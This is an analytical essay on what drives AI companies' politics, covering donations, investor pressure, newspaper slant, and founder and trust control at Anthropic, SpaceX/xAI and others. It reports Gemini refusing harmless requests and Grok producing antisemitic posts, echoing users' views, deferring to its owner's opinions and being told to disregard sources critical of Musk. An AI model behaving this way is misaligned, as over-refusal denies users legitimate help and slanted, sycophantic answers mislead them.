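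Neither network simply backed the party in power. The newsletter Citation Needed tracked both networks' spending before the general election. Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats. Most of that $8 million probably went on a Democratic primary in New York, where the network was trying to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Spending against one Democrat in a primary helps another. Public First's network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. Local conditions also matter. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that in Texas, a Republican stronghold, Leading the Future had spent only on Republicans by mid-March.

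According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, Leading the Future kept supporting Democrats even though the White House was reportedly unhappy about donations to the network. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because the network's donors had a great deal to gain from the president's goodwill. But the network was close to the administration on policy, since both wanted to override state AI laws. Its donors may have cared more about getting that policy through Congress, which might require votes from both parties.

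Anthropic went further and funded opposition to a policy that the governing party supported. It gave to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns against federal efforts to freeze state AI rules without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic was also in dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Critics cited by Citation Needed suggest that the regulation Anthropic wants would benefit its business, so its spending could still serve its shareholders. But a company that put the government's favour first would be unlikely to choose this cause.

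AI super PACs spent heavily in primaries and safe seats, which also suggests that their donors want friends in Congress whichever party wins. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. The most expensive race was the New York primary, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge calculated. Donors who mainly wanted Republicans to keep Congress would have concentrated on those races.

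The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods Leading the Future copied, took a bigger partisan risk. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) recounts that the industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but Brown won. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

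### Why donations are so small

Companies give far less to politicians than they would be expected to if gifts bought favourable policy. Economists call this the Tullock puzzle, after Gordon Tullock, who raised it in 1972. In the 2000 elections, US defence companies and people connected with them gave about $13.2 million to candidates and parties. The government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts that year, or roughly $10,000 for every dollar donated. The AI industry's $180 million is about 0.01% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Campaign Legal Center values at close to $1 trillion each.

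One explanation is that donations buy little beyond access, and that officials often favour a policy for other reasons. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's early spending on Trump produced clear "returns" in influence over policy, but an administration that already wanted light AI regulation could have acted the same way without the gifts. If donations buy little, giving to the winner is a cheap courtesy and weak evidence of how a company will behave when pleasing the government is expensive.

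Defenders of the theory can answer that campaign money is only a small part of what companies offer. In Italy, where advertisers could enrich the prime minister directly, the sums were much larger. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that regulated companies expected about €2 billion in benefits, the same order of magnitude as Mediaset's extra profit. They inferred this figure from the advertising, so it measures the benefits companies expected rather than those they received. A president might also value public praise, a new factory or an end to criticism more than another $1 million.

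The most valuable thing an AI company can offer the party in power could be its product, because a chatbot answers questions about the government for millions of people. If companies follow the party in power in their products as well as their donations, chatbots' answers should move towards a new president's positions soon after an election and move back when the other party wins. The shift should also be larger at companies that depend more on government contracts or approvals, even when their users hold the same opinions as other companies' users.

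## The case that companies follow investors, customers and staff

Companies also depend on investors, customers and staff. If enough of these people share a political view, a company may adopt it even when the government holds the opposite one, as Disney did in Florida after its employees protested. The company can still be seeking profit, since these people affect its earnings or share price. But its politics should change as these groups change, which usually happens slowly, and not simply because a new president takes office.

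### Partisan tweets by large companies

The most detailed evidence comes from Twitter (now X). *Partisan Corporate Speech* (Cassidy and Kempf, 2025) compares about 4.4 million tweets by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with about 8 million tweets by members of Congress. It excludes replies, which mostly dealt with customer service.

They broke each tweet into pairs of neighbouring words, such as "gun violence" or "border security". For each year, they estimated how likely Republicans and Democrats in Congress were to use each pair, after allowing for differences in the politicians' age, education, home state and other characteristics. Each company tweet then received a score between 0 and 1:

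score = R / (R + D)

Here R is the product of the probabilities that a Republican would use each of the tweet's word pairs, and D is the same product for a Democrat. If a tweet contains two pairs that Democrats each use nine times as often as Republicans, D is 81 times as large as R, and the score is 1/82, or about 0.01. Cassidy and Kempf classed tweets scoring 0.03 or less as Democratic-sounding and those scoring 0.97 or more as Republican-sounding. They treated tweets about a company's own business as neutral, so an oil company's tweet about its pipeline does not count as Republican.

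The score measures how a tweet sounds, which may differ from what the company meant. After George Floyd's death in 2020, Duke Energy pledged $1 million to groups working for social justice and racial equality, in a tweet that scored about 0.00006. Many companies' tweets honouring veterans count as Republican, though plenty of Democrats would also send them.

About 0.5% of company tweets were partisan until late 2017. The share was more than 6% in June 2022, when many companies celebrated Pride month and some criticised the Supreme Court for overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The first jump, in November 2017, included many Republican-sounding tweets about the tax cuts then before Congress. From early 2019, most of the growth came from Democratic-sounding tweets on subjects such as diversity, climate change and Black History Month. Cassidy and Kempf found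 no similar split in a random sample of tweets or in politicians' tweets, so companies were not simply copying everyone else on Twitter.

The timing counts against the view that companies follow the party in power. Companies began to sound more like Donald Trump's opponents two years before he left office in January 2021. But Democrats had just taken control of the House of Representatives, and the trend continued after they won the presidency and the Senate, so a wish to please the party in power may have contributed later.

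The shift was also broad. In some months of 2021, more than 60% of the companies that tweeted sent at least one Democratic-sounding tweet, compared with an average of 12.5% between 2012 and 2017. Companies with Republican chief executives shifted too, as did companies based in Texas and those with few workers in Democratic states. Companies that sell to the public shifted somewhat more than those that sell to other businesses, but the materials sector, which includes makers of chemicals and packaging, became one of the most Democratic-sounding. Cassidy and Kempf conclude that pressure from customers or staff can't fully explain the change. Pressure from large investors might, because they own shares in almost every big company.

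Most of this was only talk. About 7% of the partisan tweets included a donation, a measurable target or another concrete commitment.

### How share prices responded

Cassidy and Kempf found that share prices fell slightly after companies posted partisan tweets, whereas one might expect prices to rise if investors wanted companies to speak out. They studied 8,990 partisan tweets by 541 companies, using only a company's first tweet on each topic and leaving out tweets sent close to an earnings announcement. The average abnormal return between the day of the tweet and ten trading days later was −21.3 basis points, a loss of $213 million for a company worth $100 billion. For the quarter of tweets that differed most from a company's usual tone, the average was −29.5 basis points.

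Prices barely moved on the day of the tweet and then drifted down for more than two weeks. The delay is a little odd, since investors could read the tweet immediately, and more unrelated news can affect prices over a longer window. In a July 2024 draft, Cassidy and Kempf (2024) reported returns close to zero around the average partisan tweet. A later revision compared each company with a weighted blend of other companies and found that prices fell immediately after surprising partisan statements, mostly when companies were responding to outside events. The evidence that surprising statements lower share prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that partisan statements in general do.

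The fall was smaller when investors were likely to agree with the tweet. For surprising tweets, an increase of one standard deviation in investors' agreement went with a return 23.6 basis points higher over the same period. This measure of agreement is rough, because Cassidy and Kempf assumed that sustainable funds, which choose investments partly on environmental and social grounds, would like Democratic-sounding tweets and dislike Republican-sounding ones. Agreement with staff helped the share price for a few days, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after ten days. It made no significant difference whether the chief executive belonged to the party the tweet sounded like.

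### Why a company might speak anyway

Cassidy and Kempf explain the falling prices with a model in which the least sympathetic investors determine what a share is worth. The model has two groups of investors, Democrats and Republicans, who care about both a share's payout and the company's politics. Neither group has enough money to own the whole company. When a political controversy arises, the company must side with one group.

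Suppose each share will pay out $100. Democratic investors value it at $4 more if the company takes their side and $4 less if it opposes them. Republican investors care less about politics, so for them the difference is $1. If the company sides with the Democrats, they would be willing to pay up to $104, but they can't afford all the shares. Republicans have to hold the rest, and they won't pay more than $99. All shares sell at the same price, so the price is $99:

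price = payout − the opposed investors' dislike of the company's position

If the company sided with the Republicans, it would need reluctant Democrats to hold its shares, and the price would be $96. So a company that wants the highest share price sides with the Democrats, even though its price still falls below $100. Some of the fall may come before the controversy. If investors already thought a controversy was 30% likely, the price would be $99.70 beforehand and would fall only another 70 cents when the controversy began.

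The same model can explain why companies spoke more often and sounded more Democratic. If Democratic investors start to care more about companies' politics, controversies become more frequent and companies have more reason to avoid offending those investors. Cassidy and Kempf suggest that this happened as sustainable investing grew.

Cassidy and Kempf's argument relies heavily on assuming that companies can't stay silent. If silence had no consequences, the price would stay at $100, and a manager who cared only about the share price would say nothing. They reply that once many companies have spoken about an issue, people often take silence as disagreement. This seems plausible for the weeks after George Floyd's death, but less so for a routine tweet about Pride month. The later finding that prices fell mostly after responses to outside events fits the model fairly well, because companies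 don't choose when those events happen. But nobody can observe how the same company's shares would have moved if it had kept quiet.

A company might also accept a lower share price for reasons outside the model. A statement might help it keep engineers who would be expensive to replace, a benefit that investors could be slow to notice. Or its executives might make the statement because they agree with it, at the shareholders' expense.

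Shareholders can even want a statement that lowers shareholder value, as measured by the share price. In the example, Democratic investors pay $99 for something they value at $104, and the share price doesn't reflect that gain.

### BlackRock's letter

One way to test whether investors helped cause the shift is to look at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In January 2019 its chief executive, Larry Fink, wrote to other chief executives that people were pushing companies "to wade into sensitive social and political issues", and told them that "the world needs your leadership".

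If companies were responding to BlackRock, those in which it owned more shares should have changed more. Cassidy and Kempf measured the percentage of a company's tweets that sounded Democratic minus the percentage that sounded Republican. Before Fink's letter, companies with high and low BlackRock ownership sounded about equally partisan. A gap appeared in the quarter he published it, and afterwards the measure rose by 0.48 percentage points more at companies in the top quartile for BlackRock ownership than at those in the bottom.

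That effect is modest compared with the 3.6-point rise in the average for all companies between 2012 and 2022. Cassidy and Kempf think the letter's full influence was larger, because BlackRock was a big shareholder in almost every company. Even in the half where it owned less, its average stake was 4.1%.

Democrats took control of the House in the same month as the letter, but every company faced the same Congress, so this can't easily explain why companies changed more when BlackRock owned more of their shares. Companies in which other institutions owned more shares shifted less towards Democratic language, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The test is therefore better evidence that one unusually outspoken investor influenced companies than that large investors do so in general.

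### What business leaders say

In 2022 Hersh and Shah sent surveys to about 10,000 wealthy Americans and analysed the answers of roughly 320 who worked at for-profit companies, many of them senior executives. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that their company leaned Democratic, but respondents from both parties tended to say that their company had moved towards the Democrats over the previous decade.

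To find out whether the shift was just for show, Hersh and Shah asked respondents what their company's most important policy issue was and which party the company agreed with on it. When the issue was economic or regulatory, 57% said the Republicans and 15% the Democrats. On other issues, such as diversity, health care and the environment, 64% said the Democrats and 9% the Republicans. About three-quarters of respondents who thought their company leaned Democratic also said it agreed with the Democrats on its most important issue.

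Respondents to Hersh and Shah's survey put employees first among the groups pushing companies towards the Democrats, but they also saw chief executives, other executives and boards pushing that way. Hersh and Shah had expected employees to stand out more. Only customers did not seem to push either way. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed Hersh, attributes the perceived shift mostly to demands from inside companies. Hersh and Shah didn't ask about shareholders, so their survey can't show whether shareholders mattered more than staff.

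Customers may have had little effect because they disagree with one another. Their attitudes can also change quickly. Morning Consult's *The Rules of Corporate Political Engagement in 2026* found that by 2026, after many companies had retreated from diversity language, 60% of Republicans trusted brands, compared with 42% of Democrats. In the same survey, 49% of US adults wanted companies to keep to their own business.

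Only 7% of the people Hersh and Shah contacted replied, and those who did may have been describing a change in themselves. Among respondents, 90% of registered Democrats still considered themselves Democrats, but only 67% of registered Republicans still considered themselves Republicans. Axios' *Corporate America's leftward shift* (2024) reported that Reilly Steel of Columbia Law School also found that business leaders, once a key source of Republican support, had become "ideologically fractured". Some companies may have shifted politically because the people running them did, without much pressure from anyone else.

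### Donations after January 6

Companies' commitments faced a harder test after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Hours after the attack, 139 House Republicans voted against certifying Joe Biden's election victory. More than 100 large companies pledged to stop giving to the members of Congress who voted this way, known as objectors, according to ProPublica's *Fortune 500 Companies Have Given Millions to Election Deniers Since Jan. 6*. Meli and Gawehns, in *Guardians of Democracy?*, found that 38% of the political action committees (PACs) at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the country by revenue, announced a pause in donations.

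Many of the pauses were short. Fortune (2021) reported that Fortune 500 companies and related trade groups gave objectors almost nothing that January and $28,000 in February, but that their total for the year had passed $6.8 million by the end of October. Over the 2021–22 election cycle, 70% of Fortune 500 PACs gave to at least one House objector, compared with 82% in 2017–18. Home Depot had said it was pausing to review its donations, but it then gave objectors $450,000, $45,500 more than in the previous cycle, according to the campaign group Accountable.us (2023).

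Roll Call's *PAC money to electoral count objectors fell 10 percent* (2023) reports that corporate and trade association PACs gave objectors 10% less than in the 2020 cycle, counting only objectors who ran in both elections. The difference looks much larger when objectors are compared with other Republicans. Meli and Gawehns estimate that a House objector received about $180,000 less from Fortune 500 PACs than a similar Republican who had voted to certify the result. That is a large gap, since the average House Republican received just under $200,000. In the 2018 cycle, the same objectors had received about as much as their colleagues.

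But each company's share of this penalty was small, averaging about $560 per objector across the 322 active Fortune 500 PACs. Meli and Gawehns estimate that a post in the Republican leadership was still worth about $344,000, so objectors in the leadership could expect more money than ordinary members who had voted to certify.

Staff probably influenced the penalty, because those who fund a company's PAC can stop giving if they dislike its choices. Meli and Gawehns cite research showing that PACs cut their giving more in 2021 at companies where more employees were Democrats. Research published by LSE (2022) also suggests that who a company's stakeholders are affects where it donates. Companies in the most Republican states were more likely to fund objectors, according to the political science site Good Authority, though they may also have had more objectors representing them.

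Following the party in power doesn't explain the penalty well. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, which made it less risky to offend any Republican, including those who had voted to certify. The study warrants some caution because it presents Fortune 500 companies as defenders of democracy, and one of its two authors worked for the Public Affairs Council, whose clients include such companies.

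### Newspapers and their readers

Newspapers are a closer precedent for chatbots than most companies' tweets and donations are, because a newspaper's political slant is part of the product. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 US daily newspapers with a method similar to the one Cassidy and Kempf later used. A newspaper counted as more Republican if its news coverage more often used phrases that Republicans in Congress favored, such as "death tax". In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

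Newspapers sold better in places where people shared their slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro used this to estimate each newspaper's most profitable slant, and found that the average newspaper was already close to it. Moving one standard deviation away would have cost a newspaper about 18% of its variable profit, though this estimate is imprecise.

Readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in slant among newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity explained about 4%, too little to distinguish from zero. Both figures are low partly because counting phrases is a crude way to measure slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate that about 63% of the variation is measurement error, so readers may account for roughly half of the real differences between newspapers.

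Gentzkow and Shapiro also tested whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics rather than followed them. They used local church attendance from 1972 to 1998, which predicts how an area votes but is unlikely to depend on its newspaper's slant, and got a similar result. They found no sign that newspapers leaned towards the party of their state's governor or their local members of the House. This counts against the view that companies follow the party in power, though a governor has less to offer a newspaper than a president has to offer a company with federal contracts.

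If AI companies behave like newspapers, their chatbots' answers should lean the way their users do. Most of the newspapers served one area and could suit its residents. A leading chatbot has users in every state and many other countries, so its developer would have to aim near the average user's views or adjust the answers to each person. Developers with different customers should produce models that lean differently. A chatbot sold mainly to young graduates in big cities might lean left for purely commercial reasons. Users can also react to a developer's other business, as they did in 2026 to AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon.

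The finding that owners hardly matter may not apply to AI. Gentzkow and Shapiro relied mainly on chains that owned several local newspapers, and they left out national papers such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. A chatbot sold nationwide by a company with one dominant founder is more like those national papers.

### Google's image generator

Google had to respond to a political row over its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, three weeks after adding an image generator to it. Gizmodo (2024) reported that when users asked for historical pictures, Gemini produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse to show white people. Critics called Google "woke", according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. They included Elon Musk, whose company xAI sells a competing chatbot. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating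 images of people.

Google seems to have designed the feature with its customers in mind. Jack Krawczyk, who helped lead the product, initially said that showing a wide range of people was generally good "because people around the world use it", but that Gemini was "missing the mark here" (Fox Business, *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*).

Raghavan (2024) apologised on Google's behalf the day after the pause, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the model to show varied people without allowing for requests where variety made no sense, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

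Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% on Monday 26 February, cutting its value by about $70 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. The total fall since the pause reached 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, in Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. The S&P 500 fell 0.3% over the same days, according to DP Tribune's version of that story. If Alphabet's shares normally move one-for-one with the market, the abnormal return was about −5.1%, or $92 billion. That is 24 times the average fall that Cassidy and Kempf found after a partisan tweet.

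Investors may have cared more about Google's competence than its politics. In February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell 9% in a day, losing $100 billion in value, after its earlier chatbot, Bard, made a factual error unrelated to politics in a demonstration, according to Michigan Public's *Google shares drop $100 billion* (2023). By the time of the Gemini episode, investors were pressing Google to release AI products quickly, and OpenAI had just unveiled an impressive video generator, according to Fortune (2024). Any embarrassing failure could have made investors doubt that Google would keep up. The Gemini images were already public on the Thursday of the pause, two trading days before the large fall that followed, so other news may have contributed.

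Complaints from users and public critics are a better explanation for why Google paused the feature than the fall, most of which came after the pause. Google said it would not bring back images of people until it had improved them significantly, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's growing pains* (2024). Its co-founder Sergey Brin later conceded that the company had "definitely messed up", Fortune reported. But Google blamed the way it had pursued variety in the images and did not give up that aim.

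Pressure from the party in the White House is also an unlikely explanation, since Joe Biden was president and most of the anger came from the right. Republicans did control the House and had a good chance of winning the presidency that November. But Google had a simpler reason to act, because a user of any party who asks for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 wants an accurate one. It would have faced a harder choice if the images had been accurate but politically divisive, because changing them would have pleased some customers and annoyed others.

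## The case that founders and controlling owners decide

Shareholders who blamed Google's managers for the Gemini episode could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote the managers out. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them slightly more than half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. Outside shareholders have little formal power at most other leading AI companies either. People who don't need to fear a shareholder vote can follow their own politics, even if that lowers the share price somewhat. They can also court a government, so their control alone doesn't predict which side a company will take.

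### Who holds the votes

Founders usually keep control through a dual-class structure, in which their shares carry more votes than the public's. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). For example, suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and the public owns 87 with one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%.

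SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and uses the same ten-to-one ratio, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk had 85.1% of the votes when SpaceX filed to go public, investingLive (2026) reported. He would have more than 82% after the offering, based on a later version of the filing cited in JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026).

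Musk is also unusually hard to dismiss as SpaceX's chief executive, because only holders of its ten-vote shares can remove him, and he controls those shares. Pension fund overseers complained about this in a letter described by Fortune (2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because controlling shareholders normally rely on their power to replace the board. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026) warned that buyers of the ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" in SpaceX's governance.

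OpenAI has no founder with a voting majority. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so to a large extent they supervise themselves. Among these companies, only Microsoft has no controlling owner, and each of its shares carries one vote.

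| Company and chatbot | Who has control | Extent of control |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Gemini) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Slightly more than half of the votes |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% of the votes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No single holder | One vote per share |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Elon Musk | More than 82% of the votes |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director |
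| Anthropic (Claude) | Seven co-founders, and a trust | 50.1% of general votes (founders); four of seven directors (trust) |

Investors have increasingly accepted such terms. In 2025, 41% of US share listings had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dual-class technology companies that listed after 1980 outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while single-class ones lagged slightly. This suggests that shareholders haven't generally lost money by giving up their votes. It doesn't show that founder control raises returns, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control.

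### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic split control between two groups before its shares began trading in November 2026. Its founders' company holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove most of the directors. Neither share gives its holder any claim on profits.

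The founders can approve or block anything that goes to a general shareholder vote, which could include a sale of the company. They also elect the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. They have to act together. Lichtenberg notes that if most of them can't agree, their votes follow the split among public shareholders. New share sales don't dilute the 50.1%, and a founder can keep a say after giving away nearly all of their stock. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

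The founders' power is very large relative to their stakes. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. By that measure, each founder owns roughly 1.4%, and all seven together own about 10%.

Anthropic's trust can replace four of the seven directors, and through them it could force out the chief executive. It cannot veto a sale or a shareholder resolution itself. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If managers rewrote Claude's guidelines to please a president, the trustees could not reverse the change, but they could replace directors who had tolerated it.

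The trust also has less control over its fourth director than over the other three. When it names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can object and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on the committee. If employees sided with the founders, the director they protected and the three the founders elect would together form a majority of the board. This may be part of what Mowshowitz means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) when he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

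**Outside shareholders** can't normally block anything. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, and Amazon and Google hold shares with the same financial rights but almost no votes. Outside investors had slightly more formal power before the listing, when holders of preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders now control the election to that seat, so investors have less say over the board even though Anthropic has many new shareholders.

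Shareholders also have a weak legal case if Anthropic passes up profit, because it is a public benefit corporation. Besides shareholders' interests, it must consider the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can cite that duty if investors sue over a costly safety decision. But Delaware law lets only shareholders enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thinks Claude is politically biased can't sue Anthropic under it.

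It is hard to predict whether the trust would resist the founders. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees now choose their own successors. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who once advised the Republican senator John McCain. The trust's internal agreement is not public, according to loops, so outsiders can't check every condition on its powers.

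### Executives' own politics

Voting rights show who could set a company's politics, but not whether they act on their own beliefs. In *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2022) looked for signs that executives' beliefs affect how companies are run. They matched top executives at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US companies, to voter registration records from 2008 to 2020. Executive teams became more uniform in party affiliation, partly because the share of Republicans among executives rose and partly because executives increasingly worked with people from their own party.

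An example shows the difference between these two causes. Suppose 60% of executives are Republicans and 40% are Democrats, and companies ignore party when they hire. Two colleagues chosen at random will belong to the same party 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the Republican share rises to 70% and companies still ignore party, the figure rises to 58%. Agreement is evidence of sorting only if it exceeds the rate expected by chance.

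Fos and colleagues also found that executives in their team's political minority were more likely to leave. Share prices reacted worse to these departures than to others, which suggests that shareholders wanted some of these executives to stay. This supports the view that executives' politics can override shareholder value. But the study looked at who works together, and a team can become more Republican without the company changing its public positions. Cassidy and Kempf found that companies with Republican chief executives also began to sound more Democratic on Twitter.

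Donations by executives are harder to interpret, because an executive can use a personal gift to help the company. Teso (2021), in *What Drives Corporate Elites’ Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, extended his earlier study to 401,557 leaders of 14,807 US companies between 1999 and 2018. His test looks at what happens when a member of Congress joins a committee that matters to the executive's company:

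chance of a donation = α + δ + ξ + β × relevance

Here α covers every lasting connection between one executive and one member, such as a shared ideology or an old friendship. δ covers how attractive the member is to all donors in that election, and ξ covers how willing the executive is to donate to anyone that year. Relevance is 1 if the member sits on a committee that matters to the company and 0 if not. β is the extra chance of a donation that comes with the committee seat, after accounting for the other terms.

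Teso found that a politician's seat on a relevant committee raised the chance of a donation from an executive by 11%. In the earlier data, the increase was 18% for members of the majority party and only 5% for members of the minority. An executive's ideology is unlikely to change when a politician joins a committee, so some of this giving must be an attempt to gain influence. Personal donations are also easier to miss than a company's official ones. Teso repeats a corporate PAC officer's story about John Kerry, a Democratic senator who publicly refused PAC money. Kerry's staff called the company anyway to say that he expected $5,000 from its executives personally.

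Even so, influence-seeking accounts for only about 13% of the gap between what executives gave to relevant members and to others. Teso considers this a lower bound, and personal beliefs may not explain all of the rest. But the executives' giving that he attributes to influence-seeking equaled about 53% of everything their companies' PACs gave to members of Congress.

An AI executive's donation is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of the values the company will build into its chatbot. The chatbot itself is better evidence, especially when the person who controls the company has said what he wants the chatbot to do.

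### Grok in 2025

If controlling owners decide, a chatbot's answers should change when its owner wants them to, whether or not there has just been an election. Grok is a useful test because Musk often says publicly what he wants. In 2023 he said he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" and complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct. When users found that Grok gave left-leaning answers too, he said the cause was "woke nonsense" on the internet and promised to move Grok closer to political neutrality.

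In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. The unauthorised change about South Africa followed in May. Musk, who was born there, had often said that the country's white farmers were victims of persecution. Both changes favoured him or views he had expressed, though neither incident proves that he gave an order.

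The link is clearer in June, when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. He then announced plans to have a new version of Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and to retrain the model on the result. He also asked users for facts that were politically incorrect but true.

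On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Within days, xAI's published prompt included new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

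xAI later gave a more complicated explanation. It said that a separate software update, live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions for Grok's account on X. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. Musk himself said that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The antisemitic posts are therefore poor evidence of what he wanted. The published instructions are better evidence, since they closely match his complaints in June.

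In the New York Times article *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the changes by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok. By 11 July, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The overall change was in the direction Musk wanted, but an owner with precise control would probably not have produced such a mixture. Survey questions are also a narrow test, since most people don't ask a chatbot to choose from a list of opinions.

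One change to Grok's answers came closer to following a direct request from Musk. In July, its answer to what most threatened Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it the next morning. In the next version, the answer was low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects.

A wish to please the party in power is a less convincing explanation for these changes. Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump, but they fell out publicly in June 2025, and Trump threatened to end his companies' government contracts. On 5 July, around the time xAI rewrote the prompt, Musk announced that he would form a rival party. A more conservative Grok might still have pleased Republicans, so the two explanations overlap. But the changes match Musk's specific complaints better than they match his relations with Trump. xAI may also have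 wanted to satisfy conservative users of X, though it responded quickly to Musk's own complaints.

An owner's views can also affect a chatbot without anyone asking for it. When xAI released Grok 4 that July, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the prompt telling the model to search for them. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this.

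Musk's difficulties with Grok also show the limits of an owner's control. He had wanted it to answer differently since 2023 and was still complaining about its answers in the summer of 2025. He could get the prompt changed within hours, but that did not remove what the model had learned from its training data, and clumsy instructions produced answers that embarrassed the company.

### Capital, suppliers and staff

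The main objection to this view is that a controlling owner still needs other people's money. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing, by Mowshowitz's count. Its share sales the next month added about $117 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Together, these sums cover less than a third of the commitments, so Anthropic will need the rest from customers, lenders or new investors. A political decision that frightened any of these groups could cost the company money.

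Suppliers may have more influence than their votes give them. Google provides Anthropic with computing and financing, and Broadcom supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. Both bought shares in November. Neither can outvote the founders, but Anthropic would struggle to replace either quickly. A supplier that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could press Anthropic to avoid a confrontation.

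The founders have money at stake too. At the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which should make them worry less about their personal wealth, though they might still care how much they can give away.

Investors' willingness to buy shares with few votes weakens the objection. A founder in strong demand can bargain for control as well as cash. In early 2024, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX*, Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI without about 25% of the votes and would otherwise "prefer to build products outside of Tesla". Tesla's investors needed him at least as much as he needed them. A founder whose company is short of money would have much less leverage.

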